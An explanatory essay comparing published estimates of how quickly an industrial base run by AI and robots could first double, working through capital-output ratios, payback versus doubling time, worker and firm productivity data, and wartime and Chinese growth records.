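# How fast an AI-run industrial base could first double: estimates, assumptions and bottlenecks

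## What does it mean for an industrial base to double, and how fast does it happen now?

An industrial base is the set of factories, machines, mines, power plants and transport that produces physical goods. Some of those goods are factories, machines and power plants, so an industrial base can enlarge itself. At present it does so slowly, largely because new plants need people to run them. Several researchers have estimated how fast it could grow if artificial intelligence (AI) did the planning, design and management, and robots under its control did the manual work. They conclude that with roughly present technology the base could double in something like a year. In the most detailed model of the path from today's economy, the first doubling of energy output takes closer to four years.

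Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the Oxford institute Forethought, gave the prospect its name: an industrial explosion is accelerating physical growth in which automated factories build more automated factories. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed calculations. They fill a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gave a shorter account for general readers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is his term for AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.)

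In this literature, capital means the durable things people make in order to produce other things, such as lathes, warehouses and blast furnaces. Capital wears out, so a country has to keep building just to maintain its stock. In the US accounts that Binder uses, equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year and structures lose 2 to 4 per cent.

A quantity growing at a steady continuous rate of g per year doubles in 0.69/g years, because after t years it is e^(gt) times its starting value, and e^0.69 is about 2. At a rate of 0.69 per year, it doubles every year. At 0.03 per year, roughly the growth rate of the world economy in recent decades, it doubles every 23 years. A continuous rate of 0.69 per year produces 100 per cent growth over twelve months because the newly added part also grows, but at 0.03 the continuous rate and the yearly percentage increase are almost the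 same.

### Why growth is slow today

A rich country could build many more factories than it does. Binder's explanation is that there would be no workers to staff them or to use the extra machines and tools they made. So people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

In textbook growth theory, output is proportional to K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital and L is labour. With α at about one third, a common textbook value, doubling capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26 per cent. Doubling both doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. But as 80,000 Hours explains in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a society can turn extra output into more capital but not into more workers.

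Doubling time depends heavily on the share of output that is reinvested, as some illustrative numbers show. Suppose a base has $3 of capital for every $1 of yearly output, and 5 per cent of the capital wears out each year. Replacing it takes 15 cents of each dollar of output. If the owners reinvest 20 cents, 5 cents are left for expansion, so the capital grows by 1.7 per cent a year and doubles in about 41 years. If they reinvest everything, 85 cents are left, the growth rate is 0.28 per year, and the capital doubles in about two and a half years with the same technology. Today, reinvesting everything would fail because there would be too few workers to operate most of the new machines.

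If machines can replace workers, output can rise in proportion to capital. Economists call this the AK model. *The limits to explosive growth*, a critique from the Foundation for American Innovation, traces several forecasts of explosive growth to this model. It correctly notes that the simplest version sets α, the exponent on capital, to 1, so adding capital never brings diminishing returns. Binder makes a similar assumption for each industry, though he also tests what happens when mines have to work poorer ores. The assumption depends on machines being able to replace all the labour that production needs.

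### What AI changes, and what robots change further

Cognitive labour is the mental work of planning, design, management and control. AI that supplied only this would ease the limit but not remove it. Engineers and managers would no longer be scarce, and former office workers could move to workshops and building sites, but each new factory would still need manual workers. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat this stage, in which AI directs human workers, as a one-time gain in output.

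Once machines also do the physical work, industry can manufacture its own workforce, because a robot is a capital good like any other. Full automation means that machines do all the cognitive and physical work needed to produce goods and more machines. Davidson and Hadshar picture an array of machines in many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Only the array as a whole can reproduce, so full automation does not require a robot that can copy itself. Doubling an industrial base therefore means doubling the steelworks and substations along with the robots.

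Binder thinks the second step would follow soon after the first. He argues that an AI that could do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, and that the hardware is good enough, because operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to lag, because physical tasks are more varied, data about them costs more to gather, and building millions of humanoids would take years even with a perfect design. They differ partly because Binder is writing about skill, while Davidson and Hadshar are also considering how many robots exist. Binder's own model of the transition starts with almost no robots.

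### What exactly doubles

Researchers who write about a doubling do not all count the same thing.

- Davidson and Hadshar count robots, together with other machines that do physical work.
- Binder counts physical output: the tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity that lie behind the dollar figures in official accounts. When he models the path from today's economy, he uses energy production as the best single proxy for the whole, since everything needs energy.
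- Other models use gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all goods and services. 80,000 Hours cites one by the research group Epoch AI, in which output grows by 30 per cent a year, a doubling every 2.6 years, once a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000.
- One can also count the capital stock, meaning the plant and equipment in place.

These measures can grow at very different rates. Output can double while the capital stock barely changes, if factories go from one shift a day to three. The number of robots can double many times while the power supply hardly grows, and Davidson and Hadshar note that it would not at first double at the same rate as industry, because robots would be far fewer than people. GDP has a different weakness, because it weights each good by its price. Binder declines to convert his results into GDP because the prices of manufactured goods would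 collapse once machines made everything, including more machines. For the early years, physical output, cross-checked against energy, is the most informative measure, and the number of robots is probably the least informative.

Davidson and Hadshar use the "initial" speed of autonomous robots to mean the steady rate at which robots would multiply with current physical technology, before better designs speed things up. This differs from the speed of the first doubling, which starts from the factories and mines that exist today. Binder, replying to a reader of his first instalment, separated the question "how fast do things grow given the stuff around today?" from how fast they could grow with today's technology and a capital stock suited to fast growth.

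Part 1 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers only a capital stock already suited to rapid expansion, and estimates that it would double in about a year. Part 2 starts from the actual US economy, which produces many consumer goods and services but relatively little machinery and metal. That economy would have to build up its capital-goods industries before it could expand at full speed. In Binder's model, energy output takes about four years to double if plants are used as intensively as they are today, and about two more years to double again.

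### The record so far

Growth has been far slower than this over the very long run. 80,000 Hours gives rough figures of perhaps 0.1 per cent a year after farming began, which means doubling in about 700 years, and over 1 per cent a year since the industrial revolution, which means doubling in less than 70 years.

For industry alone, the longest convenient series is the US index of industrial production. It now covers manufacturing, mining, and electric and gas utilities, according to *Industrial Production*, a page on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service. The index stood at 4.88 in 1919 and did not reach twice that level until 1941. Output grew faster during the war, doubling in about four years as the index rose from 7.55 in 1939 to 15.33 in 1943. The fastest wartime growth was 26 per cent in 1941, a pace that would double output every three years if sustained. The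 index reached 16.49 in 1944, then fell by 14 per cent in 1945.

The wartime figures are limited evidence that an industrial base can double in four years. Output in 1939 was almost exactly the same as in 1929, and had fallen 21 per cent as recently as 1938, so the expansion began with idle plant and idle workers. Much of the added output was also weapons, which cannot be used to build factories. The War Production Board, in *War Production in 1944* (1945), put munitions at $61.3 billion of a total output of $199 billion, and noted that plant construction declined steadily through the year. Some of the new output came from existing industries that switched products. The car and freight-car industry, for example, made large numbers of planes and tanks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Celebrating 100 Years of the Industrial Production Index*.

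The Board reported that by 1944 the country had largely solved its shortages of materials and facilities, and that manpower appeared to be the only really tight resource. This bears directly on Binder's argument because it is what one would expect if workers are the final limit on industrial growth. But the armed forces were also taking workers away, and the Board described the problem more as scattered local and skill shortages than as an overall lack of people.

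US industrial output has barely grown since 2017. The same index, with 2017 set at 100, stood at 103.95 in September 2026, according to Equibles' *Industrial Production*, which republishes the official series. At that pace, output would take more than 150 years to double.

China is the better example of sustained, large-scale growth. Its official statistics show electricity generation roughly tripling between 2000 and 2010, a doubling about every six years, and industrial output grew at a similar pace. China also had tens of millions of farm workers to move into the new plants. A steady doubling time of one year would be about four times as fast as the United States in the war and six times as fast as China in that decade. A first doubling of energy in four years would be much closer to past growth rates, but still one and a half times China's pace, in an economy that already uses a great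 deal of energy.

The world's stock of robots has not grown much faster than China's power supply did. Davidson and Hadshar put its most recent doubling at six years, and newer figures imply slightly slower growth. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, counted 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier and over twice the number seven years before. At 9 per cent a year, the stock doubles in eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, but the stock rose by only about 410,000, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced retired ones. China's stock has grown faster than the world's, from 1 million in 2021 to 2 million in 2024, as China Daily (2025) reported from the federation's count.

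### Why a single product can double much faster

Some products have much higher growth rates than any of these. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates 2025 output at about 16,000 humanoid robots, doubling every six months; 81,000 four-legged robots, doubling every ten months; and 570,000 robotic arms, doubling every eight years. Epoch AI warns that the humanoid trend starts from a tiny and unusual base.

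Humanoid output can grow this fast mostly because it is still small. To double an output of 16,000 humanoids, manufacturers need motors, batteries and sensors for 16,000 more, which is very few compared with the roughly 90 million cars made worldwide each year. They can buy these parts from suppliers who mostly serve other customers. Twelve doublings would bring humanoid output to about 65 million a year, but long before then manufacturers would be bidding against the car industry for the same metals and components, and could grow only about as fast as their suppliers. An industrial base as a whole has no outside suppliers, so it has to double its own production of steel, cement and electricity.

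Davidson and Hadshar cite as a precedent that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each of those products grew inside an economy that was itself growing by a few per cent a year.

A short payback time can be similarly misleading. Payback time is how long a piece of capital takes to produce output worth its own cost. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in about six weeks. But the number of robots could not double every six weeks, because a robot needs a building, machines, materials and power to produce anything, and those take far longer to reproduce.

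Growth is also uneven in Binder's model of the transition. In Part 2, machinery and primary metals double within months because the United States now makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth would require. Utilities double last because energy is already a large part of the economy and new generating capacity takes a lot of capital.

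## How much more could be produced with AI directing human workers?

If AI learns to run factories before robots can staff them, AI will direct the work for a time while people still do the manual labor. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold in this period. The evidence on workers, firms and machines supports a smaller gain, probably between twofold and fivefold, until industry can add more machines.

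In this scenario, manual workers carry cameras and microphones, perhaps just a phone, and AI watches the work and tells each person what to do next. It also uses the recordings to improve the whole production process. On a large construction project, it could track hundreds of people at once and adjust the schedule as they worked.

The tenfold figure is the product of three factors:

- Individual workers become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
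- Firms become about three times as productive, because top firms outperform the average by about that much.
- The manual workforce doubles, as people whose office jobs AI has taken over move to manual work.

Multiplying these gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. They present the calculation as rough and also think AI might push workers beyond today's best human performance.

### Bringing workers up to the level of the best

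Davidson and Hadshar rely on two measurements of how much workers' output differs. In a selection of mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation of output (the typical distance from the average) was 20 per cent of the average. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the average, roughly the best in 700, produces 1.6 times as much as the average worker. The same calculation for a British warehouse gives 1.9 times. To double output per worker, AI would therefore have to make the average worker slightly better than the best in 700.

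*It does not matter how hard you work* (Sheveleva, Jones and Harris, 2023) analysed 2.6 million warehouse transactions by 540 people unpacking deliveries into storage for a large retailer. With products of average difficulty, workers at the 90th percentile handled 1.9 times as much as workers at the 10th. The average worker is about halfway between them, so raising everyone to the 90th-percentile level would increase output by only 30 to 40 per cent.

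Differences between products explained over half of the variation in unpacking speed, while differences between workers explained 12 per cent. The average worker was 4.6 times as productive with easy products as with difficult ones. AI could not gain much from this difference by reassigning tasks, since somebody still has to unpack the difficult products. It might gain something by giving workers the products they handle best, or by getting suppliers to change their packaging.

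The potential gain also depends on how much thinking a job involves. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, put the standard deviation of output between workers at 19 per cent of the average in simple jobs, 32 per cent in moderately complex ones and 48 per cent in highly complex ones. A worker three standard deviations above the average would therefore produce nearly twice the average output in a moderately complex job, but less than 1.6 times the average in a simple one. AI guidance should help most where judgement separates good workers from bad ones, as in finding a fault in a machine. It should help less with manual skills such as welding, because a novice who is told where to weld still needs practice to develop a steady hand.

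In the comments on Davidson and Hadshar's note, David Manheim objected that a bell curve may badly underestimate the best workers. In some occupations the top performers produce many times the average. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) lists the conditions for such extremes, including output with no ceiling, complex and autonomous work, and success that breeds further success. These conditions fit novelists well, because a publisher can sell unlimited copies of one book. The objection has little force for most manual work, because output there is limited by what each worker can physically do, as when a bricklayer has to lay every brick.

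Davidson and Hadshar's figures describe differences in output between people doing similar work, mainly in the United States. The gap between rich and poor countries is far wider, so AI that supplied engineering and management skills could raise output more in a poor country, provided the workers also had good machines and reliable electricity.

### Running firms better

The threefold gain from better-run firms is the largest factor and the least certain. Davidson and Hadshar use three papers on productivity differences between firms to calculate that an improvement of two standard deviations would multiply productivity by 1.7 to 3.7. They don't assume a larger improvement because AI without advanced robots would be slow to improve a firm's physical equipment.

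The possible gain depends heavily on how one defines productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024), a data release with the US Census Bureau, covers plants in 86 manufacturing industries. In the average industry in 2021, a plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work as one at the 25th, but only about 1.6 times as much per unit of all inputs combined (total factor productivity). Much of the advantage per hour must therefore come from using more machinery and materials per worker, which better management alone cannot supply.

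Davidson and Hadshar's two standard deviations, applied to these figures, give a fourfold gain in output per hour but only a twofold gain in total factor productivity. The twofold figure applies to an economy that has not yet built more machines. It is still approximate, because it assumes a well-behaved distribution. In *Measuring productivity dispersion*, Yang, Heinrich and colleagues found that value added per worker has very long tails across firms and is negative at some of them.

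Binder expects a much smaller gain from management. In the third part of his series, he estimates that a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50 per cent more output from its inputs than the average plant. He then uses work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors to consider how much of that advantage AI could spread to other plants. They combined a survey of management practices in US factories with data on research spending, information technology and employees' education. Together, these four factors accounted for about a third of the gap in total factor productivity between firms near the top and those near the bottom.

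Binder treats that third as the part AI could close, and attributes the rest to pricing, location and measurement error. Because the statistics are based on revenue, a firm that charges more for the same product looks more productive. On his assumptions, the average factory would gain only 10 to 15 per cent.

This estimate may be too low because Bloom and his co-authors compared existing firms, none of which has an expert watching every machine and worker all day. Their result is also a correlation, so it cannot show what would happen if a badly run plant adopted better practices.

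Bloom and four other economists tested that directly in a randomised trial in India, reported in 2013. They gave five months of free consulting to 14 textile plants, while six comparison plants received only a one-month diagnosis. The consultants introduced practices such as regular maintenance, systematic recording of defects and better control of stock. In the first year, productivity at the 14 plants rose 17 per cent relative to the comparison plants.

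That is good evidence that better management raises output, although 20 plants is a small sample. The plants also started with poor practices, so the same advice would probably achieve less in a typical American factory. AI could give better advice and stay for longer than five months, but a 17 per cent increase is still far short of a threefold one.

### More workers with the same machines

There would be enough people to double the manual workforce. About a fifth of employed Americans work in production, construction, maintenance or transport, and about three-fifths have managerial, professional, sales or office jobs. Moving a third of the second group into manual work would double the number of manual workers.

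It is less clear what equipment the new workers would use. In the textbook formula from the previous section, with an exponent of one third on capital, doubling the workforce without adding machines raises output by about 60 per cent. Making each existing worker twice as productive has the same effect, since the formula counts such a worker as two. If the ratio of machines to output stayed the same, producing ten times as much would require ten times as many machines.

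Factories can produce more with their existing machines by running them longer. A week has 168 hours, so a plant that runs a single 40-hour shift could operate about four times as long, and one that runs two shifts on weekdays could operate about twice as long. Steelworks and chemical plants generally run day and night already. Longer hours alone could raise output tenfold only if the average plant now ran about 17 hours a week.

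The rest would have to come from faster machines, less waste or more machines. A skilled operator can reduce stoppages and scrap, but a furnace still takes a certain time to heat a batch of metal. Industries also supply one another, so a car factory that tripled its hours would need three times as much steel, and steel mills that already run all night couldn't make it by adding hours.

The table below shows how much these limits matter. Both alternative cases hold the number of machines fixed and use the textbook formula. The higher one assumes that workers could become twice as productive and uses the twofold gain in total factor productivity for firms. The lower one uses the 30 to 40 per cent gain from the warehouse data and Binder's figure for management.

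| Source of gain | Davidson and Hadshar | Higher case, existing machines | Lower case, existing machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Combined | 12, rounded to 10 | about 5 | about 2 |

The higher case probably counts some gains twice. The most productive firms tend to employ the most skilled people in each occupation, so part of the productivity gap between firms comes from differences in workers' skill. On the other hand, where a plant is empty at night, a new shift could be as productive as the existing one, and doubling the workforce would double output. If every plant were like that, the higher case would be a factor of between six and seven.

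Output could rise more in dollars than in tonnes. A car manufacturer might switch to making robots, which need much less metal per dollar of value. That would help build up an automated industry, but it would not mean producing ten times as much steel or electricity.

Davidson and Hadshar describe a sixfold reduction in the time robots would take to double in number, the product of their first two factors, as aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly.

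### How quickly the gain could come, and why it would stop

AI guidance needs software and cheap sensors, so Davidson and Hadshar think firms could in principle introduce it quite quickly. They add that the pace would depend on regulation and on how well people adapted.

Retraining would probably be the slowest part. Former accountants could soon move materials around a building site under instruction, but many skilled trades need months or years of practice, and some require a licence. Many office workers also live far from the factories and mines where they would be needed, or are not fit enough for heavy work. Higher wages would attract some of them. Davidson and Hadshar think pay for physical work might rise in this period, though they are less sure it would if many people moved into it at once.

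Constant monitoring would meet resistance too. German law, for example, gives works councils a say over devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that higher productivity could come at the expense of freedom. Workers might also object that recordings of their work could help train the robots that replace them.

People also find ways around systems that measure them. The British warehouse paid a bonus for output above a threshold, and its managers told Sheveleva and colleagues they were concerned that employees were trying to influence which products the delivery drivers brought them. Workers would have similar reasons to game an AI system that assigned work and measured results.

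Even if all these difficulties disappeared, the gain would happen only once. After accountants and other office workers had moved to factories and plants were running 168 hours a week, further growth would again depend on the number of workers, as it does now. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, AI-directed human labour is only an opening phase, before self-reproducing machines make repeated doubling possible.

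A one-time gain could look much like an industrial explosion while it lasted. If output rose fivefold over five years, it would double about every two years and two months. Growth would then slow sharply unless robots had become good and numerous enough to take over.

A modest gain could still make the later stages arrive much sooner, because people currently consume about four-fifths of output. If output doubled and consumption stayed the same, the amount left for new capital would rise sixfold, from 20 to 120 for every 100 units produced today. But industries that now make consumer goods or provide services could not all switch to making machines at once.

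## Where does the estimate of about one year come from?

In an appendix to their note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, once robots can do manual work, the stock of robots and other machines would at first double in about a year. They reach the figure in two ways, by comparing the value of American factories with the value of what those factories produce, and by estimating how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price. Both methods assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI that controls machines as well as people control their bodies.

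The factory-based comparison is the sounder of the two. With some corrections, it gives a doubling time of about two years if factories stay as productive as they are now, and about one year if AI doubles their output with the same equipment.

### Factories that make factories

Davidson and Hadshar reason that a $1 billion factory producing $1 billion of new factory equipment a year could double the stock of such equipment in one year, or in two years if it produced only half as much. They apply this to all US manufacturing, which had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and $2.6 trillion of value added in 2022, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Value added is a firm's sales minus the materials, parts and services it buys from other firms.

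The note gives both figures in billions of dollars, but they must be trillions, since US manufacturing adds well over $2 trillion of value a year. Either way, 5.4 divided by 2.6 is 2.1 years. The note's summary table also inverts both this division and the one in the robot calculation, but the worked examples divide correctly, so the results aren't affected.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which would lengthen the doubling time, but they consider this a small effect because determined builders have finished very ambitious factories in less than a year. The ratio also ignores the cost of labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. Robots would probably cost less than the workers they replaced, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh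 the remaining cost. Finally, they suggest that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

This last factor shortens the estimate from two years to one, and it has the weakest support. It is scaled down from the sixfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from better workers and better-run firms when AI directs people. But it is unclear why the gain from better workers should still apply after robots have replaced them. The gain from better management is more relevant, and the evidence in the previous section suggested it was between 10 per cent and a factor of two for a given set of machines. Running the machines for longer hours could increase output further, but Davidson and Hadshar have already used that gain to offset the cost of robots.

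### Why a payback time is not a doubling time

Dividing capital by yearly output gives a payback time, which Davidson and Hadshar treat as a doubling time. The two differ because new capital can start producing long before the old capital has paid for itself. For example, a machine finished in January can help build other machines in February.

If each dollar of capital produces 48 cents of new capital a year, the growth rate is 0.48 and the doubling time is 0.69/0.48, or 1.4 years. That is about 69 per cent of the payback time, which is 1/0.48, or 2.1 years. This calculation assumes that owners reinvest everything, nothing wears out and new capital starts work at once.

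In reality capital does wear out, and a new plant produces nothing while it is under construction. Suppose 8 per cent of the capital wears out each year, which is a plausible average for a mixture of equipment and buildings. Suppose also that each dollar spent on new capital waits half a year before it starts producing, as would happen on average if builders took a year to finish a factory and spent the money evenly. The new plant that opens today was then paid for out of the output of half a year ago, when the base was smaller. The growth rate g has to satisfy

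g + 0.08 = 0.48 × e^(−0.5g)

and the solution is 0.33 per year, a doubling time of 2.1 years. The table gives the same calculation for more productive factories.

| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Doubling time with no wear or waiting | With 8 per cent wear | With wear and a half-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2022 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 15 per cent higher | 1.3 years | 1.5 years | 1.8 years |
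| Twice as high | 0.7 years | 0.8 years | 1.1 years |
| Four times as high | 0.4 years | 0.4 years | 0.7 years |

The corrected doubling time at today's productivity happens to equal the payback time. Confusing payback with doubling made the estimate too long, but leaving out wear and waiting shortened it by about the same amount. The table also shows that waiting makes up a larger share of the doubling time as growth speeds up, reaching over 40 per cent with four times the output.

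All these figures assume that owners reinvest everything. Davidson acknowledged this in a comment on the note, and said that if people went on consuming four-fifths of output, each doubling would take five times as long. Even that is too optimistic, because some of the remaining fifth would have to replace worn-out capital. In the example above, doubling would then take about 40 years.

Value added also leaves out the capital of suppliers outside manufacturing. The $5.4 trillion includes the steelworks and foundries that supply a machine-tool maker, but not the iron mines, power plants and railways they all depend on, or the equipment of the construction firms that build new factories. All of these would have to grow too. It's unclear whether counting them would raise or lower the estimate, because power plants need a lot of capital for each dollar of yearly output and construction firms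 need rather little. Binder's input-output model, which the next section explains, includes suppliers and still gives roughly a year.

### A robot that earns back its price

For the robot calculation, Davidson and Hadshar imagine that robots suddenly become available tomorrow that can do every physical task as well as a person, cost what humanoid robots cost now, and reproduce without human help. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could do three times as much work by running day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar double this because AI would direct it to work as skilfully as the most productive people. The robot would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to produce, it pays for itself in five months.

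The inputs are uncertain. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a humanoid costs $30,000 to $150,000 to produce, which would mean a payback time of six weeks to seven and a half months. To justify doubling the robot's output, they cite a study in which a worker one standard deviation above the typical worker was twice as productive, but elsewhere they cite a difference of only 20 per cent for mostly manual jobs.

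Davidson and Hadshar think the doubling time would be longer than five months, for two reasons. The first is the cost of factories. A robot's price includes only a small charge for the building and machinery that made it, because the manufacturer spreads their cost over many years of production. If the robot population doubled every year, manufacturers would keep needing new factories and have to pay for them much faster. With costs normally spread over ten years, a one-year doubling time would raise this charge tenfold, and a two-year doubling time would raise it fivefold. They think the fivefold increase would be affordable, since each robot would earn several times its own price in two years.

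How much this matters depends on the share of the robot's price that pays for factories. A robot earns $240,000 × T in T years. If a fifth of the price is for factories, the robot has to earn $80,000 for everything else plus $20,000 × 10/T for the factories, which takes 1.1 years. If half the price is for factories, it takes a little over one and a half years. These are payback times, so the doubling times would be shorter if new factories could open immediately. But the motors and steel in a robot also came from factories whose owners spread their costs over many years. The share should therefore include factories across the whole supply chain, which makes it larger than the robot manufacturer's accounts suggest.

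The other reason is how quickly factories would have to be built. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, but doubling the robot population in five months would mean building factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to be very expensive and probably impossible without better technology, but they think the extra cost would be small at a two-year doubling time. For these two reasons, they move their estimate to between one and two years.

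They then bring it back to about a year or less by assuming that half the cost of a robot is pay for human cognitive labour, which AI would do for almost nothing. They offer no breakdown of robot costs to support that figure. It also isn't clear that cheaper robots would double the population sooner if the limit is how quickly builders can finish a factory. Cheaper engineering lowers the cost of new factories but does little to shorten the time concrete takes to set.

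A more basic problem with valuing robots at today's wages is that later robots would be worth less than the first ones unless other machines had multiplied as well. The first robots would replace workers who are scarce and have plenty of equipment to use. In the textbook production function with an exponent of one third on capital, having eight times as much labour and the same equipment halves the value of an additional worker. So $240,000 a year is a reasonable value for an early robot but a poor guide to the value of the hundred-millionth. Davidson and Hadshar rightly put less weight on the robot calculation than on the one based on factories.

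### One year or a few years?

Davidson and Hadshar reach inconsistent conclusions about the initial doubling time. In the main text, they say it might be "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade", but at the end of the appendix they say it is likely to be on the order of a few years.

The longer figure is odd because the considerations just before it mostly point towards faster growth. In reality, people would help to build the robots. Manufacturers could also convert existing factories, and the technology would probably have improved by the time they needed new ones. Of these considerations, only the two-year doubling of products such as solar panels suggests a longer time.

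The two statements are compatible if read as a rough range of one to three years. Davidson and Hadshar describe their work as a rough research note and are less confident than usual in its methods, so quoting "one year" alone would overstate the estimate's precision.

### Would land and raw materials become too expensive?

One commenter on the note objected that it ignored the basic economics of production. Robots would make labour cheap, but factories also need land, energy and raw materials. As demand for these inputs rose, their prices would rise sharply and hold back growth, however many robots there were. The commenter gave the example of mines, where companies typically spend over a decade on exploration and feasibility studies, nearly two years on planning and permits, and more than two and a half years on construction.

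Davidson replied that the calculation already includes resources implicitly. A dollar of value added can come from mining ore as well as from making machines, so the ratio of capital to value added covers both. He accepted that raw materials become more expensive as the best deposits run out. But he said that people had found new deposits or learned to use less in the past, and he saw no reason to expect them to do worse in future.

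Davidson also argued that an industry could double in less than three years even if a mine takes three years to build. It could double its robots every year and increase its mines eightfold in each three-year cycle. To do this, it would have to start building mines for a base eight times its present size and pay for them out of its present output. Davidson thinks it could afford to, because mines cost much less than the rest of the capital stock.

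Davidson's reply about resources is only partly convincing. The $2.6 trillion is value added in manufacturing, so it excludes mining. The ratio also reflects today's prices and ore quality. If the next doubling had to use poorer deposits, each dollar of mining equipment would produce less, and growth would slow. Davidson agreed that raw materials deserved a longer investigation, but he did not answer the point about land, which official figures for fixed capital leave out. Land is probably a minor problem for the first few doublings, since factories occupy a tiny fraction of it and much of the rest is cheap, though sites with a port and a strong power connection are much scarcer.

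### Other short estimates

Robin Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, used a standard growth model to estimate that world output could double every 18 months. Binder cites this as being in line with his own result, but Hanson was modelling something quite different. In his model, machines start to take over human jobs when computers become cheap enough, and computer prices keep halving every two years. The growth rate is

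(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.45

where 0.01 is the yearly improvement in general technology, 0.35 is the rate at which computer prices fall, 0.27 is the combined exponent on computers and labour, and 0.5 is the exponent on all other capital. Before machines replace people, the model gives growth of 4.3 per cent a year, a doubling every 16 years.

Over nine-tenths of the numerator comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling, the growth rate would return to 0.01/0.23, or 4.3 per cent. Davidson and Hadshar hold the technology for making computers fixed, and under that assumption Hanson's model produces no industrial explosion. The result is also very sensitive to the exponents. Hanson notes that raising them by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months. He leaves out wear and assumes that new capital is available instantly.

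Hanson thought such fast growth should not be dismissed, partly because he had extrapolated from past world growth that the economy would shift to doubling every one or two years around 2025. He warned that this extrapolation was very uncertain. That date has passed, and the world economy still takes over 20 years to double.

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), the engineer Carl Feynman estimated the labour needed to build the machines in a machine shop, a workshop with the lathes, mills and grinders needed to make metal parts. He added up the machines' prices, subtracted the cost of the steel, and treated the rest as labour, which came to about a year's work for one machinist. He then asked a professional machinist, who gave a similar answer.

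Feynman's design is a shed one metre on each side, filled with robot arms and machine tools a fifth of normal size. He argues that these tools work five times as fast as full-size ones, because their parts move at the same speed over a fifth of the distance. The robot is also four times as fast as the machinist because it works around the clock, but he halves its speed because he expects it to be clumsy. A year divided by 5 and by 4, then multiplied by 2, is about five weeks. At full size, the same arithmetic gives six months.

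These are the times a workshop takes to copy itself when somebody else supplies the parts. The shed weighs 50 kilograms and copies itself from a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts. According to Feynman, a full-sized shop with the same equipment would weigh 6,250 kilograms. One commenter objected that the bought-in parts are a small share of the weight but a much larger share of the effort, since steel is comparatively easy to work. Feynman agrees that the electronics are far more valuable per kilogram, and his plan for a billion sheds within three years requires a billion packs of such parts.

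Each shed also uses 3 kilowatts of electricity continuously. At typical outputs, the solar panels needed to supply it would weigh roughly 700 kilograms, over ten times as much as the shed. Feynman would use windmills and eventually add a steel mill, but he has not worked out what tools and materials the windmills would need. So five weeks may be a fair estimate for a small workshop inside an economy that supplies everything else, but it is not an estimate for an industrial base.

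In 1980, NASA commissioned a study of a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself from lunar soil. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of such designs, gives its mass as 100 tons and its replication time as one year. Nobody has built anything like it, so the year is probably best read as a design target. The survey finds that replication time tends to rise with the fourth root of a machine's mass, but this rule is very loose. Another design included in the same trend weighs 443 tons, so the rule implies that it should take about one and a half times as long as the lunar factory to copy itself, but it takes 54 years.

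A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note estimated the doubling time from energy, citing the NASA study and later work on self-copying space probes. Making a kilogram of machinery takes about 100 million joules, and machinery handles between 1 and 10 watts per kilogram. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a doubling time of between four months and three years. The calculation is crude, but it uses no prices or wages, so it avoids the weaknesses of the robot calculation.

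*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a robot economy that grows even faster. It supports this partly by pointing out that a modern car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. Like the example of Feynman's workshop, this comparison leaves out suppliers, because the factory buys its steel and most of its parts. In an exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo suggested that the note implied a pace perhaps two to four times slower than the one in his scenario.

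Part of their disagreement is about learning. Manufacturers get better at making a product as they make more of it, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent AI would learn faster, so costs would fall more with each doubling. Davidson expects AI to learn perhaps ten times as much from each robot, which would give a single jump in efficiency and then the same rate of improvement as before. The usual kind of learning makes only a modest difference to the first doubling. If the growth rate rises smoothly, learning shortens the first doubling by about 11 per cent when the growth rate takes three doublings of the robots to double, and by 28 per cent when it takes one.

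### How independent are these estimates?

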